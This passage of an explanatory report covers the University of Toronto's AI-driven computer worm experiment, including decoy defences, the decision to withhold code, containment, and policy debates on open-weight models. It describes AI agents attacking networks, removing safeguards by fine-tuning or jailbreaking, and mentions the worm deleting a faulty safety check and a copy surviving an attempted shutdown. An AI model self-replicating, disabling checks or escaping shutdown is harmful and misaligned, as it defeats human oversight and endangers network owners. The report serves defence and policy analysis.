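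so there is a 64% chance that it touches at least one. The Toronto worm attacked every host on its network, which would have led it to all three sooner or later.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a more elaborate decoy against AI attackers. Before an attack, an AI model read a web application's source code and planned bait for it. Once an attacker took the bait, the system sent all the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so even a successful attack affected only the copy. One of the attackers was ARTEX, apparently the tool that reports linked to October's attack on the European Commission. ARTEX compromised no real target while the decoys were in place, in experiments that included 20 flaws the researchers hadn't used when designing the decoys.

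This is the most encouraging result so far for a defence against autonomous attackers, but the targets were single web applications and nothing spread between them. AI attackers can also reason about whether a host is a decoy. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), attackers that took their suspicions into account still compromised real hosts in a group that also contained decoys. Decoys are therefore more dependable as an extra way to detect an attack than as the main way to stop one.

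### Inventories and AI investigators

Forrester also told companies to keep an inventory of their own AI agents that records which tools and data each agent can use and whose permissions it has. It said companies should remove from the network any agent they can't list, monitor or control.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unapproved agents on company computers, shows how hard it would be to list them all. A scan of the computer can't detect agents that run inside virtual machines or entirely in the cloud. Network monitoring can recognise AI traffic even when it is encrypted, but not with certainty, and it doesn't identify the program or user responsible. The paper also suggests, but doesn't test, a rule that would raise an alarm when a program looks up the address of an AI service and then opens a command line. The Toronto worm would not have triggered that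 rule, because it never contacted an AI company.

An inventory of a company's AI agents would probably do more to control those agents than to find this worm. It could still help indirectly, since an agent with broad permissions is a valuable target for attackers, and a complete list makes an unknown agent easier to notice.

Forrester advises using AI for triage (sorting alerts by urgency), investigation and threat hunting. This addresses a more immediate problem, which is that busy staff could easily overlook an alert about the worm among many false ones. If one in ten of the Toronto worm's roughly six daily failures raised an alert and the company also received 50 false alerts a day, only about one alert in 84 would concern the worm.

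Current models are only moderately good at this work. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 370 cases based on reconstructions of 56 attacks, with logs of varying completeness. On average, the models found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could reveal, and their reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25%. That may be enough to detect an attack, but cleaning up after a worm requires finding much more. Even the Toronto researchers once missed a copy when they tried to stop them all.

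### Good practice and sales pitches

Segmentation, zero trust, limited administrator rights and off-machine monitoring are good general practice that would also help against ordinary break-ins, and a company can start on them with equipment it already owns. Decoys are an established method, and free versions exist. Forrester's call for mature AI agents is harder to separate from commercial interests, because most companies would have to buy the agents and Forrester advises clients on such purchases.

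Aviatrix, which sells security for cloud networks, responded to the worm by recommending "zero trust segmentation" and a "cloud native security fabric". The segmentation advice is sensible, and the Toronto team gave it too. "Cloud native security fabric" is Aviatrix's name for its own product, and nothing in the Toronto experiment shows that a company needs it.

Arntz writes for Malwarebytes, which sells antivirus software, but the article's household advice requires no Malwarebytes product. Arntz advises people to buy connected devices from reputable makers that supply security updates, and to avoid unofficial app stores that promise free streaming. Many home routers also offer a guest network, a simple form of segmentation that can keep a cheap TV box away from the family's computers.

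### Research on countermeasures

Nobody appears to have published a test of segmentation, zero trust or monitoring against an AI worm that adapts to its targets. The Toronto network would suit such a test. Researchers could divide it into groups, add monitoring or decoys, and measure how far a worm spreads with each defence in place.

While their paper was under peer review, Guan and colleagues promised to make their test environment freely available "upon publication". They also wrote that they were working next on countermeasures that could detect and stop similar worms. As of early December 2026, neither the environment nor a finished countermeasure from their laboratory appears to be public.

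In an October interview with AFP, republished by eNCA, Papernot said academics need far more information about real incidents to develop countermeasures quickly. They currently learn only what AI developers choose to release, so, he said, they have to spend a lot of time working out the threat themselves before they can start on a defence.

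## The decision to publish and withhold details

Papernot's team published its result but withheld the worm's code and many details of how it works. The team wrote on its project website that staying silent about the threat "would be unethical", but it also thought that a full description would help criminals. Other researchers who want to build a defence therefore depend on the team.

### From university review to preprint

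The university had no ready-made procedure for approving such a study. Ethics boards mostly protect the people who take part in research, and this experiment had no participants. Guan and colleagues write in the preprint that the university had to design new processes for the work. The team took these steps:

1. It worked with the university's research and information-security offices to make the experiment safe.
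2. It showed the findings to Canadian science, security and defence bodies and asked how to publish them without helping attackers.
3. It removed details from the paper, altering it "significantly" by its own account.
4. It released the paper as a preprint on 2 June, without waiting for peer review.
5. It began setting up a vetting process with the university, through which qualified researchers could request the code for defensive work.

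Neither the website nor the University of Toronto's announcement names the government bodies consulted or describes their advice. Defence Research and Development Canada, a government agency, was a partner in one of the grants that paid for the research. If it was also consulted, it was advising on work it had helped to fund. The researchers say the final judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks was their own.

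Papernot felt compelled to go public "as early as possible", according to the university. The last tests used flaws that became public in May, so the preprint appeared at most about a month after those tests. Waiting for peer review, which often takes many months, would have delayed the warning. But reviewers might have caught the mistaken 73.8% figure that several news outlets repeated.

### What the team withheld

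| Part of the work | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Open-weight, released in 2025, fits on one GPU | Its name |
| Harness | The order of the stages and some of the reasoning steps | The other steps and most details of how it works |
| Installation tools | Their general purpose | Most details of how they work |
| Results | Success rates for each host and common types of failure | – |
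| Code | None | All of it |

Withholding the model's name probably does little to stop attackers, who can choose among many open-weight models, including better ones released since. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether this model's safety training was unusually weak. The harness is more important to withhold, because building it took the team the most expertise.

The withheld harness is what other scientists would most need. Guan and colleagues conclude that a good harness matters more than a powerful model. Testing that claim directly would require running other models in the Toronto harness, or the Toronto model in other harnesses. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, though they can check the arithmetic in the published tables.

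### Would attackers have built it anyway?

AI researchers had already disagreed about whether to publish such work. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes one camp that wants restraint when publication would empower bad actors, and another that wants openness to make people aware of the risks and support those working on defences.

The Toronto team argues mainly that silence would not have kept the idea from attackers. On its website, the team describes similar research as "likely underway elsewhere", including among criminals and state hackers. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security agreed, telling TechTarget that if a defender has thought of something, "we can comfortably presume" that an attacker has started building it.

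There is some evidence for this presumption. Daniel dos Santos, head of research at the security company Forescout, told the trade publication CSO that his team had seen criminals on underground forums discussing how capable AI models had become, although building a worm takes more than knowing about the models. The evidence is stronger for legitimate researchers, because Palisade published its self-replication study, which could have encouraged others, almost four weeks before the Toronto preprint.

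### Who needed the warning

Guan and colleagues wanted to reach small businesses and individuals as well as governments and security companies. A confidential briefing could not have reached them all. Much of the advice that followed, such as installing updates and not reusing passwords, works only if millions of people hear and follow it.

The experiment also provided a measurement where many people had only assumed that small models were too weak to drive a worm. A private assurance that this assumption was wrong would have been easy to dismiss.

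Bob Hutchins defended the work in Live Science, saying that studying such a threat before criminals build it is "precisely what academia should perform". His argument supports the experiment more than its publication, since it would apply equally if the team had built the worm and reported only to the government.

The team behind an earlier prototype faced the same choice. Their worm used a language model to rewrite its own code, which failed about half the time, and to write persuasive emails that helped it spread. In *Comments on the "Synthetic Cancer" Paper*, davidrzs explained why the team had not kept the work confidential, writing that the threat would probably need "a few months to mature". Publishing early could give defenders that time to prepare.

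### What a demonstration tells attackers

The case against publication is that even a paper with no instructions gives attackers the valuable information that such a worm can work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worm costs $100,000 to build and would earn a criminal $400,000 if it worked. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 25%.

| Situation | Believed chance of success | Expected earnings | Cost to build | Worth trying? |
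|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 10% | $40,000 | $100,000 | No |
| After it, with full instructions | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| After it, with key details missing | 50% | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |

In the last row, withholding the details makes the worm more expensive to build, which cancels the encouragement. Whether this happens depends on how much work the details would save. A government agency with its own experts might save little, while a small criminal group might save a lot.

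The preprint might discourage some attackers, because it reports that the worm was slow, failed in most attempts and never faced an active defence. But it also identifies faulty attack code as the main cause of failure, so a rival team would know what to improve first.

Few people seem to have made this case in public. None of the outside experts quoted by Live Science, TechTarget, The Star or Goldman objected to the publication.

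Jamieson O'Reilly had said the result was no surprise. If capable attackers and security experts already expected it, they would have learned little from publication, so the benefit depends on reaching people who had not been paying attention. Because few attackers are skilled enough to build a worm, that group probably includes more owners of vulnerable machines than capable attackers, which favours publication.

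Nobody has reported an AI worm outside a laboratory in the six months since publication. That is weak evidence that publication did no harm, because a criminal group that started building one in June might not have finished.

### Anonymous critics

The harshest criticism came from anonymous commenters, whose expertise is impossible to check. On a discussion site popular with programmers, one compared the experiment to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Another thought the idea too obvious to need proof and accused the team of publishing the dangerous part without anything useful. This commenter wanted to see the same attack run on two networks, one with an AI defender. Others replied that measuring a threat is better than speculating about it, and that the alternative was to let somebody else work it out in secret.

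The clearest complaint about the missing details came from a commenter in the same discussion, who asked why the worm needed AI when a simple program could try every known attack on every machine. The commenter added sarcastically that the answer was apparently too dangerous to release. Another commenter pointed out that security software would easily detect such a program. Guan and colleagues argue in the preprint that a fixed program can't interpret unclear evidence or work out how to exploit a company's own setup mistakes. Running both kinds of worm on the same network would show how much the AI model adds, but outsiders can't do that with the Toronto worm.

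Another commenter mocked the plan to share the code with researchers who "pinky swear" not to leak it. Each approved researcher does add a risk, because they could lose the code or have it stolen, and nobody can take back a leaked copy.

Readers of Schneier on Security said almost nothing about the decision to publish, and much of their discussion was about old mainframe computers. The reader who objected that every machine had always been a target still hoped the mention of AI might make some people "sit up and take notice".

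### The standards the team proposed

Guan and colleagues used their experience to propose rules for similar research. They want independent experts to review a laboratory's containment separately from its scientific findings, with minimum requirements for isolating the network, monitoring it and shutting the experiment down. This review would have to happen before the experiment to prevent an accident, whereas a journal's reviewers normally see a study only after it has finished.

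Their own containment had four layers:

- Filters blocked traffic from the virtual machines unless the researchers had specifically allowed it.
- A local store of software packages imitated internet access.
- Further barriers kept the laboratory's servers from connecting to the outside world.
- A cryptographic check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test network.

The researchers ran these protections outside the virtual machines, out of reach of a worm that had already deleted one faulty safety check.

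The containment held, but the researchers missed a copy of the worm when they tried to stop one run, which is a good argument for a minimum standard for shutdowns. AI companies evidently need such rules as well as universities, given the companies' accidents during security evaluations that summer.

The other proposals concern publication. Guan and colleagues want shared criteria for deciding which details to remove, and a way for approved researchers to obtain the removed details under agreed conditions. Without shared criteria, each team decides for itself, and a careless team could publish details that others have withheld. The proposals are addressed to the research community, so they would have little effect unless universities, funders or journals made them compulsory.

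### Lessons from software flaws and bird flu

The team suggested borrowing practices from two fields with longer experience. In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a patch, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The delay protects users because the public learns of the flaw and the patch at about the same time.

That procedure doesn't work well for an AI worm. Guan and colleagues point out that no single company controls the model, the hardware and the harness. The model's developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and many of the flaws in the test already had patches. The team could warn the Canadian government, but the government couldn't issue a fix. It is also unclear when the withheld details will become safe to publish.

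A closer comparison comes from biology, where in 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board recommended leaving details of the methods out of the published papers, and officials looked for a system to share those details with researchers who needed them. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that such a system would be hard to set up quickly. The advisory board reversed its position in March after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both were published in full that year.

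The Toronto team has chosen to publish but withhold some details, a course the flu researchers eventually abandoned, and it faces the same difficulty of deciding who may see them. It has a stronger reason to keep withholding them, because someone who obtains a worm's code can run it on suitable computers, while altering a virus from written instructions still takes a laboratory and the skill to use it.

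The United States later required institutions with federal funding to review certain experiments on listed viruses, bacteria and toxins for possible misuse. A similar rule for AI would need a clear trigger, which might be any experiment in which an AI system copies itself to machines it has broken into. A list of dangerous models would not work, because the Toronto model was ordinary and the danger came from the harness. A rule based on harnesses could also cover legitimate security testing, which uses many of the same parts.

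### What has opened since June

As of early December 2026, no journal or conference appears to have published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. In June the team said it was still setting up the vetting process with the university, and there is no public sign that it has begun accepting requests.

The test environment is also still unavailable, although releasing it would be much less risky than sharing the worm because it contains only vulnerable machines. Other researchers could use it to compare their own AI attackers with the paper's results. Withholding it until the paper is published therefore delays defensive research while keeping little from attackers.

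## Proposals for rules on open-weight models

A government cannot stop an AI worm by ordering a company to close an account or withdraw a product, because, as Guan and colleagues put it, "no single vendor controls the model, the hardware, or the harness". The attacker has a downloaded copy of the model, the victims own the computers that run it, and anyone with enough skill can write the harness.

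A rule therefore has to take effect while somebody who obeys the law is still in control, which for the model means before the developer publishes its parameters (weights). Guan and colleagues ask for regulation that takes account of how easily anyone can run an open-weight model, but they don't say what it should contain. In November, Lopez Conte (2026) wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute, in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, that policy had yet to catch up with the spread of open AI among criminals and other malicious groups. The main proposals are to test models more realistically, to restrict or delay their release, and to remove dangerous knowledge from them before release.

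### Testing a model together with a harness

Guan and colleagues' most specific request is for tests that measure what a model can do inside a good harness. An evaluator would connect the same model to several harnesses, let it attack a network of vulnerable machines with each one, and record the best result rather than the average, since an attacker would use whichever harness worked best.

According to Guan and colleagues, most published tests of hacking ability covered closed models. Some tests of open models used very simple harnesses, and one study assumed that the worst an attacker could do was fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). The Toronto team did no fine-tuning, but an attacker could combine fine-tuning with the team's method. Guan and colleagues cite an experiment in which better prompts and some extra training improved the performance of a 32-billion-parameter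 model by more than 40%. This took eight hours on an H100 GPU, or about $16 at the rental price assumed earlier. A thorough test would therefore include both the original model and a fine-tuned copy.

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart have tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a whole network, which includes stealing passwords and moving between machines. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model as of June, had reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps.

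Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is far too large for the single GPU that ran the Toronto model. Agencies that test only the strongest open models would miss the small ones that a worm can carry.

Even a good test shows only the minimum danger a model poses, because a better harness written later would make the same model more dangerous. Evaluators also need a strong harness for the test, and the Toronto team has withheld the one that prompted the proposal. Finally, a test doesn't prevent harm unless somebody decides which score is too high and what the developer must then do.

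### Universities as independent testers

In September Papernot proposed that universities do some of this testing before companies release their models. In an interview published as *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (Pinto, 2026), he said universities could be a "transparency bridge" between companies, governments and the public. Universities would run powerful models in contained environments, try to break their safeguards and publish the results. Companies would gain credibility that they can't get by testing their own models, and governments could use the findings without anyone suspecting interference.

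Papernot complained that outsiders currently have to trust what companies say about their models. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove such claims without revealing trade secrets, he said, but they cost too much to use at scale. In the meantime, independent testing would check the claims.

He also said that universities "already operate under strict ethical and security guidelines". But according to the preprint he supervised, the university had to design new processes for the worm experiment. Other universities would probably have to do the same, and they would need money for GPUs and secure laboratories. Papernot's laboratory could benefit from such funding, but its experience of containing a worm is a good reason to listen to him.

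The proposal suits closed models better than open ones. Once a developer has published a model's weights, any university with the hardware can test it. But universities don't have access before publication, and a Canadian university can't make a developer in another country grant it.

Papernot said in the same interview that AI is mostly exposing how weak existing security is. He thought it would be easier to invest in basics such as stronger authentication than to hope for a sophisticated AI defence, and he didn't present testing as a substitute for ordinary security.

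### The case for limiting open releases

Supporters of limits point out that nobody can undo an open release. Halstead and Righetti (2026), writing for GovAI in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, explain that if somebody finds a way round a closed model's safeguards, the vendor can fix the problem and stop offering the old version. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the old one remains in circulation.

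AISI has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, agrees that developers can't recall them and adds that existing rules are not equipped for the risks. It also warns that users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, or get past them by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it). A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, points out that many developers of open models include few safeguards to begin with.

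The Toronto experiment is another argument for caution. A new harness allowed a small, already public model to drive a worm. A model can therefore become more dangerous after its release, when the developer can no longer change or withdraw it.

Delaying the release of open-weight models could help even if every model eventually becomes public, because owners would have more time to fix their machines before attackers got a stronger model. Open models already trail closed ones, but The Decoder reports that AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Without a rule, defenders can expect the gap to keep shrinking.

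None of these sources calls for a ban on open models. As its title suggests, *Beyond the Binary* rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A limit on the chips used for training could take effect before then, whereas a ban on exporting the model would come too late once thousands of people had downloaded it.

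### The case against limits

Papernot opposes restricting open models. He told WIRED that the solution is to make advanced AI more accessible to researchers so they can understand and reduce the risks. He accepted that people can misuse any widely available technology, but called access to open-weight models "absolutely critical for building our defenses".

In his own experiment, the team could run the worm on a network with no internet connection because it had its own copy of the model. With a vendor's model, the team would have needed a connection to the vendor and probably special permission. A company that wants AI to search its machines for weaknesses may also prefer not to send the results to an outside vendor.

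A month after the preprint, the security researcher Joshua Saxe made a broader case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). Saxe, who co-authored one of the earlier tests that Guan and colleagues consider too simple, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own more GPUs and can check software with AI before they release it. In Saxe's view, skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so they gain less from AI than defenders, who are losing and have a strong reason to adopt it. Saxe also says that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations. Saxe wants vendors to offer powerful closed models widely while monitoring for abuse, and American laboratories to release more open ones.

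The argument about skilled attackers doesn't address the main worry about the Toronto worm, which is that tailored attacks will reach small organisations and households that skilled attackers ignore. Those defenders are numerous, but many don't install free updates, let alone run AI agents. Saxe is right that what matters is "who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast", and small organisations will probably be slow to adopt them for defence.

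Saxe also says that attackers can remove the safety training from open models and train them in hacking, which can make them more useful than closed models. Saxe concludes that restricting closed models achieves little. A supporter of limits could accept the same premise and conclude that open models should be restricted instead.

Restrictions also face practical problems. Nobody can recall the 2025 model that the Toronto team used, or any of the better models released since. Restrictions would also have to work across borders, because the strongest open models come from China. The Decoder reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's closed model Fable. If that is true, even releasing a closed model can help someone else build a strong open one.

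A rule must also define which models it covers. Halstead and Righetti note that reporting requirements often apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ calculations. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training text. For an invented model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴,

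or about a quarter of the lower threshold. The rule would miss this model, although it could easily fit on one GPU. A much lower threshold would catch it, along with a great many harmless models.

Limits would also have drawbacks outside security. Some countries and companies use open models to avoid depending on a foreign supplier, and CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats a retreat from open releases as a question of "AI sovereignty".

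### Giving defenders a head start

One compromise is to let defenders use a powerful model before everyone else. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call this differential access in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They describe Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as important but limited, and want the US government to lead a larger effort.

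IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out how a developer could set up differential access. The developer first assesses what the model can do, including what it might do after others fine-tune it or build a harness for it. This assessment is similar to the harness testing that Guan and colleagues want. The developer then chooses a specific goal, such as giving early access to researchers who look for software flaws.

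Giving selected defenders a head start with an open-weight model means letting them use it before it is published. This would help most with finding unknown flaws in popular software. It would help less against the Toronto worm, which relied on reused passwords, other setup mistakes and flaws that were already public. Microsoft can't change a password that a small company has used on ten machines. To help against this kind of worm, early access would have to include the people who look after ordinary networks, and the more people have access, the harder it is to keep attackers out.

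### Removing hacking knowledge before release

Moonshot chose to publish a less dangerous model instead of delaying it. In late October the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and said it had removed hacking material from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) described the decision as coming amid growing fears of autonomous cyberattacks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the announcement unusually frank about how the company had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks.

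Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, covers the results.

| Model | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. One likely reason the reduction wasn't larger is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding. A developer that leaves out texts about attacks still has to include programming to avoid ruining the product.

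The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That could matter to an attacker who gets only one chance, but it matters much less when a program can keep trying. If the scores were the chances of success for each of three independent attempts, at least one attempt would succeed 99.3% of the time with the released model and 99.9% without the removal.

Attackers may also be able to restore knowledge that a developer has removed. Halstead and Righetti mention research on recovering information that a developer has tried to make a model forget, and note that anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model on the material its developer left out. It may be even easier to use a harness like the Toronto one, which supplied facts during the worm's operation that the small model lacked. A similar harness could replace much of what a developer removes.

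The method can hinder defenders too, because a model that is worse at attacking is probably also worse at checking a company's own network. Still, it can deter people who would use a downloaded model unmodified, and it doesn't require the cooperation of other countries or a decision about who counts as a defender. A developer could also combine it with a delay.

A worm is unlikely to carry Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 GPUs of the kind the Toronto model needed. Moonshot's precaution is more relevant to attackers who direct break-ins from a large server. Developers of small models would have to take the same precaution for it to affect worms, and small models already depend more on facts supplied by the harness.

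### GovAI's estimate of the damage

Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate the cost of making such capabilities widely available. They studied worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, like the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya. They concluded that the main obstacle to building one is finding what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit runs the attacker's code remotely without any action by the victim, gains at least administrator rights, and works against more than 10 million systems.

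Such attacks are rare, and Halstead and Righetti estimate their market price at around $10 million. WannaCry and NotPetya both used attacks that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both worms were spreading within two months of the leak.

In the study's scenario, AI removes this obstacle. A test finds that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers who work alone can develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work with the help of frontier AI. The models are open-weight and have no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti divided possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that its members could launch a destructive worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If p₁ to p₅ are the results, then

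expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack.

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that one class has a 10% chance of attacking, another has a 5% chance, and the rest have none, and that an attack would do $10 billion of damage. The chance of an attack is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, so the expected damage is $1.45 billion a year.

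Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second round in December 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

In the model, the AI scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. Halstead and Righetti took the probabilities from the respondents but set the damage per attack themselves, using a range of $1 billion to $150 billion.

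In the first round, respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. The table shows their median answers. The starting chances are calculated from the increases that Halstead and Righetti report.

| Estimate for 2026 | Group | Without further AI progress | In the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | 5% | 15% |
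| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti don't believe the respondents' starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that large worm attacks between 2009 and 2025 did damage on the order of $1 billion a year, about a tenth of the respondents' figures. The respondents' answers are more useful as evidence that the risk would rise several times over than as predictions in dollars.

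### What the respondents thought of release policies

The survey compared unrestricted open release with two alternatives. Under safeguarded access, companies keep their models closed, train them to refuse requests for attacks and work to stop jailbreaks. Under early access, the public gets a safeguarded version while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security testers use an unrestricted one. After four months, the developer publishes the unrestricted model's weights.

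The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected each alternative to reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm attack. Individual experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about how much, and some thought the effect would be small.

Respondents expected safeguarded access to stop mainly hobbyists and lone hackers. More capable attackers could bypass the safeguards, or steal the weights and sell advanced exploits to others. Vendors can watch for suspicious requests, but respondents doubted that vendors could reliably tell a criminal from a security researcher.

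For this policy, respondents also had to assume that no open-weight model was better than the best one available in August 2024. That would require every developer to have stopped improving open models, so the survey answers are weak evidence of what one company or country could achieve by keeping its own models closed.

Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders. Halstead and Righetti cite a Google team's finding that software makers took an average of 52 days in 2021 to fix the serious flaws it reported. According to the Verizon figures, organisations then need a median of 43 days to install a patch everywhere. These two steps would take up 95 of the roughly 122 days, leaving 27 to find the flaw. Half of all organisations would still be unprotected at the end. Some respondents added that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit.

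Halstead and Righetti expect new AI hacking skills to raise the risk most in the first two weeks to three months, while users are still installing patches. Defenders might begin to benefit after six to 12 months, as AI-checked software replaces older software. A four-month head start would cover the period of highest risk but end before defenders begin to benefit. Halstead and Righetti don't recommend one policy over the others, because nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the long run.

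### Why the figures don't fit the Toronto worm

The Toronto worm relied on known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, not elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti limited their study to worms that can't use AI to change their own code after release, so their estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion doesn't cover what a worm like Toronto's would cost.

The true figure could be higher if AI worms don't need elite exploits, because the lack of such exploits has held back most attackers and more of them could then launch a worm. It could also be lower, because the Toronto worm took days to spread, whereas WannaCry did its damage in about seven hours before an accidental kill switch stopped it. The Toronto prototype did no damage to data, so the experiment provides no basis for estimating a cost per machine.

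A worm that could both find elite exploits and adapt to each machine would be worse than one that could do only one of these. In the survey, the median forecasts for when AI would give moderately skilled hackers elite exploits fell between 2029 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative, and can't rule out that an open version of Mythos without safeguards would already give hackers that ability. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, an open model would match the Mythos of April 2026 between August and November 2026. Developers of open models would then face the choice that was hypothetical in the survey.

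## What governments said and did

Papernot's team shared its findings on the Toronto worm with Canada's national science, security and defence bodies before releasing the preprint, as Sagan reported in *U of T researchers use free AI models* (2026). Since then, neither the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security nor Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, appears to have said anything about the worm in public. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, doesn't appear to have issued a statement either.

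Officials said a good deal about AI and hacking in those months, and several new rules took effect. Most of this had begun before June or concerned other models, so it does not count as a response to the worm.

### Warnings about frontier models

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned business leaders that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). The signatories included the leaders of CISA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the Canadian centre.

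They didn't mention the worm. They emphasized frontier models, whereas Guan and colleagues in Toronto had argued three weeks earlier that a small, free model was already good enough.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) also warned, in a statement on 24 June, that AI could cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. It said it was tracking the threat by working with AI vendors and taking part in Project Glasswing. Those contacts are useful for learning what Mythos can do, but would be less useful against a worm that carries a downloaded model. The statement doesn't discuss open-weight models.

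The centre advised organisations to install patches promptly, divide their networks, deal with old systems, collect logs from all their machines in one place and use multifactor authentication that resists phishing. These measures would still help against the worm.

Guan and colleagues recommended some of the same measures as the Five Eyes agencies, but that doesn't show that the agencies had the worm in mind. The agencies described their list as "not new", and most of it would have been good advice when WannaCry spread in 2017.

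### What Canadian politicians discussed

On 3 June, the day after the preprint came out, the Canadian Senate debated Bill C-8, on the security of critical infrastructure. Nobody mentioned the worm, according to the Senate of Canada's *Bill Respecting Cyber Security, Amending the Telecommunications Act* (2026). The omission means little, since the news was only hours old and a committee had already finished studying the bill. When a senator asked about quantum computers, the bill's sponsor, Senator McNair, replied that the wording was general enough for later regulations to cover quantum computing and AI.

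On 15 June, Solomon appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology to discuss the national AI strategy that the government had launched on 4 June. The transcript, *Evidence Number 045* (2026), shows that the Conservative MP Raquel Dancho pressed him on why the strategy had no cybersecurity section. Dancho said that attacks "can now act and evolve on their own", which is a fair description of the Toronto worm, but neither of them mentioned it. Solomon talked about Mythos instead, and said that Canada had access to it through Project Glasswing.

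They also disagreed about money. Dancho pointed out that only $50 million of the strategy's $2.3 billion, about 2%, would go to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and that the institute doesn't specialise in defending networks. Solomon said the government was paying for cyber defence through a separate defence strategy.

Open-source AI came up only in connection with a plan to give every student an AI tool, and nobody asked what a criminal could do with a free model. Solomon said the government had to make sure the students' tool was reliable and safe.

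Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois asked whether the government would introduce an AI bill like the one in part 3 of Bill C-27, which never became law. Solomon cited the strategy's targets for jobs and AI use but didn't commit to a bill. He had just introduced a privacy bill, a week after a bill on social media, but both concern how companies treat their users.

On 1 December, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called AI a growing threat to national security and asked for international cooperation. According to Scripps News' *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026), he was responding to a theft of data from government networks, which was separate from the worm.

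### The OECD's "AI Hazard"

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the experiment in its public monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat*, classes the worm as an "AI Hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an "AI Incident", in which harm has already happened.

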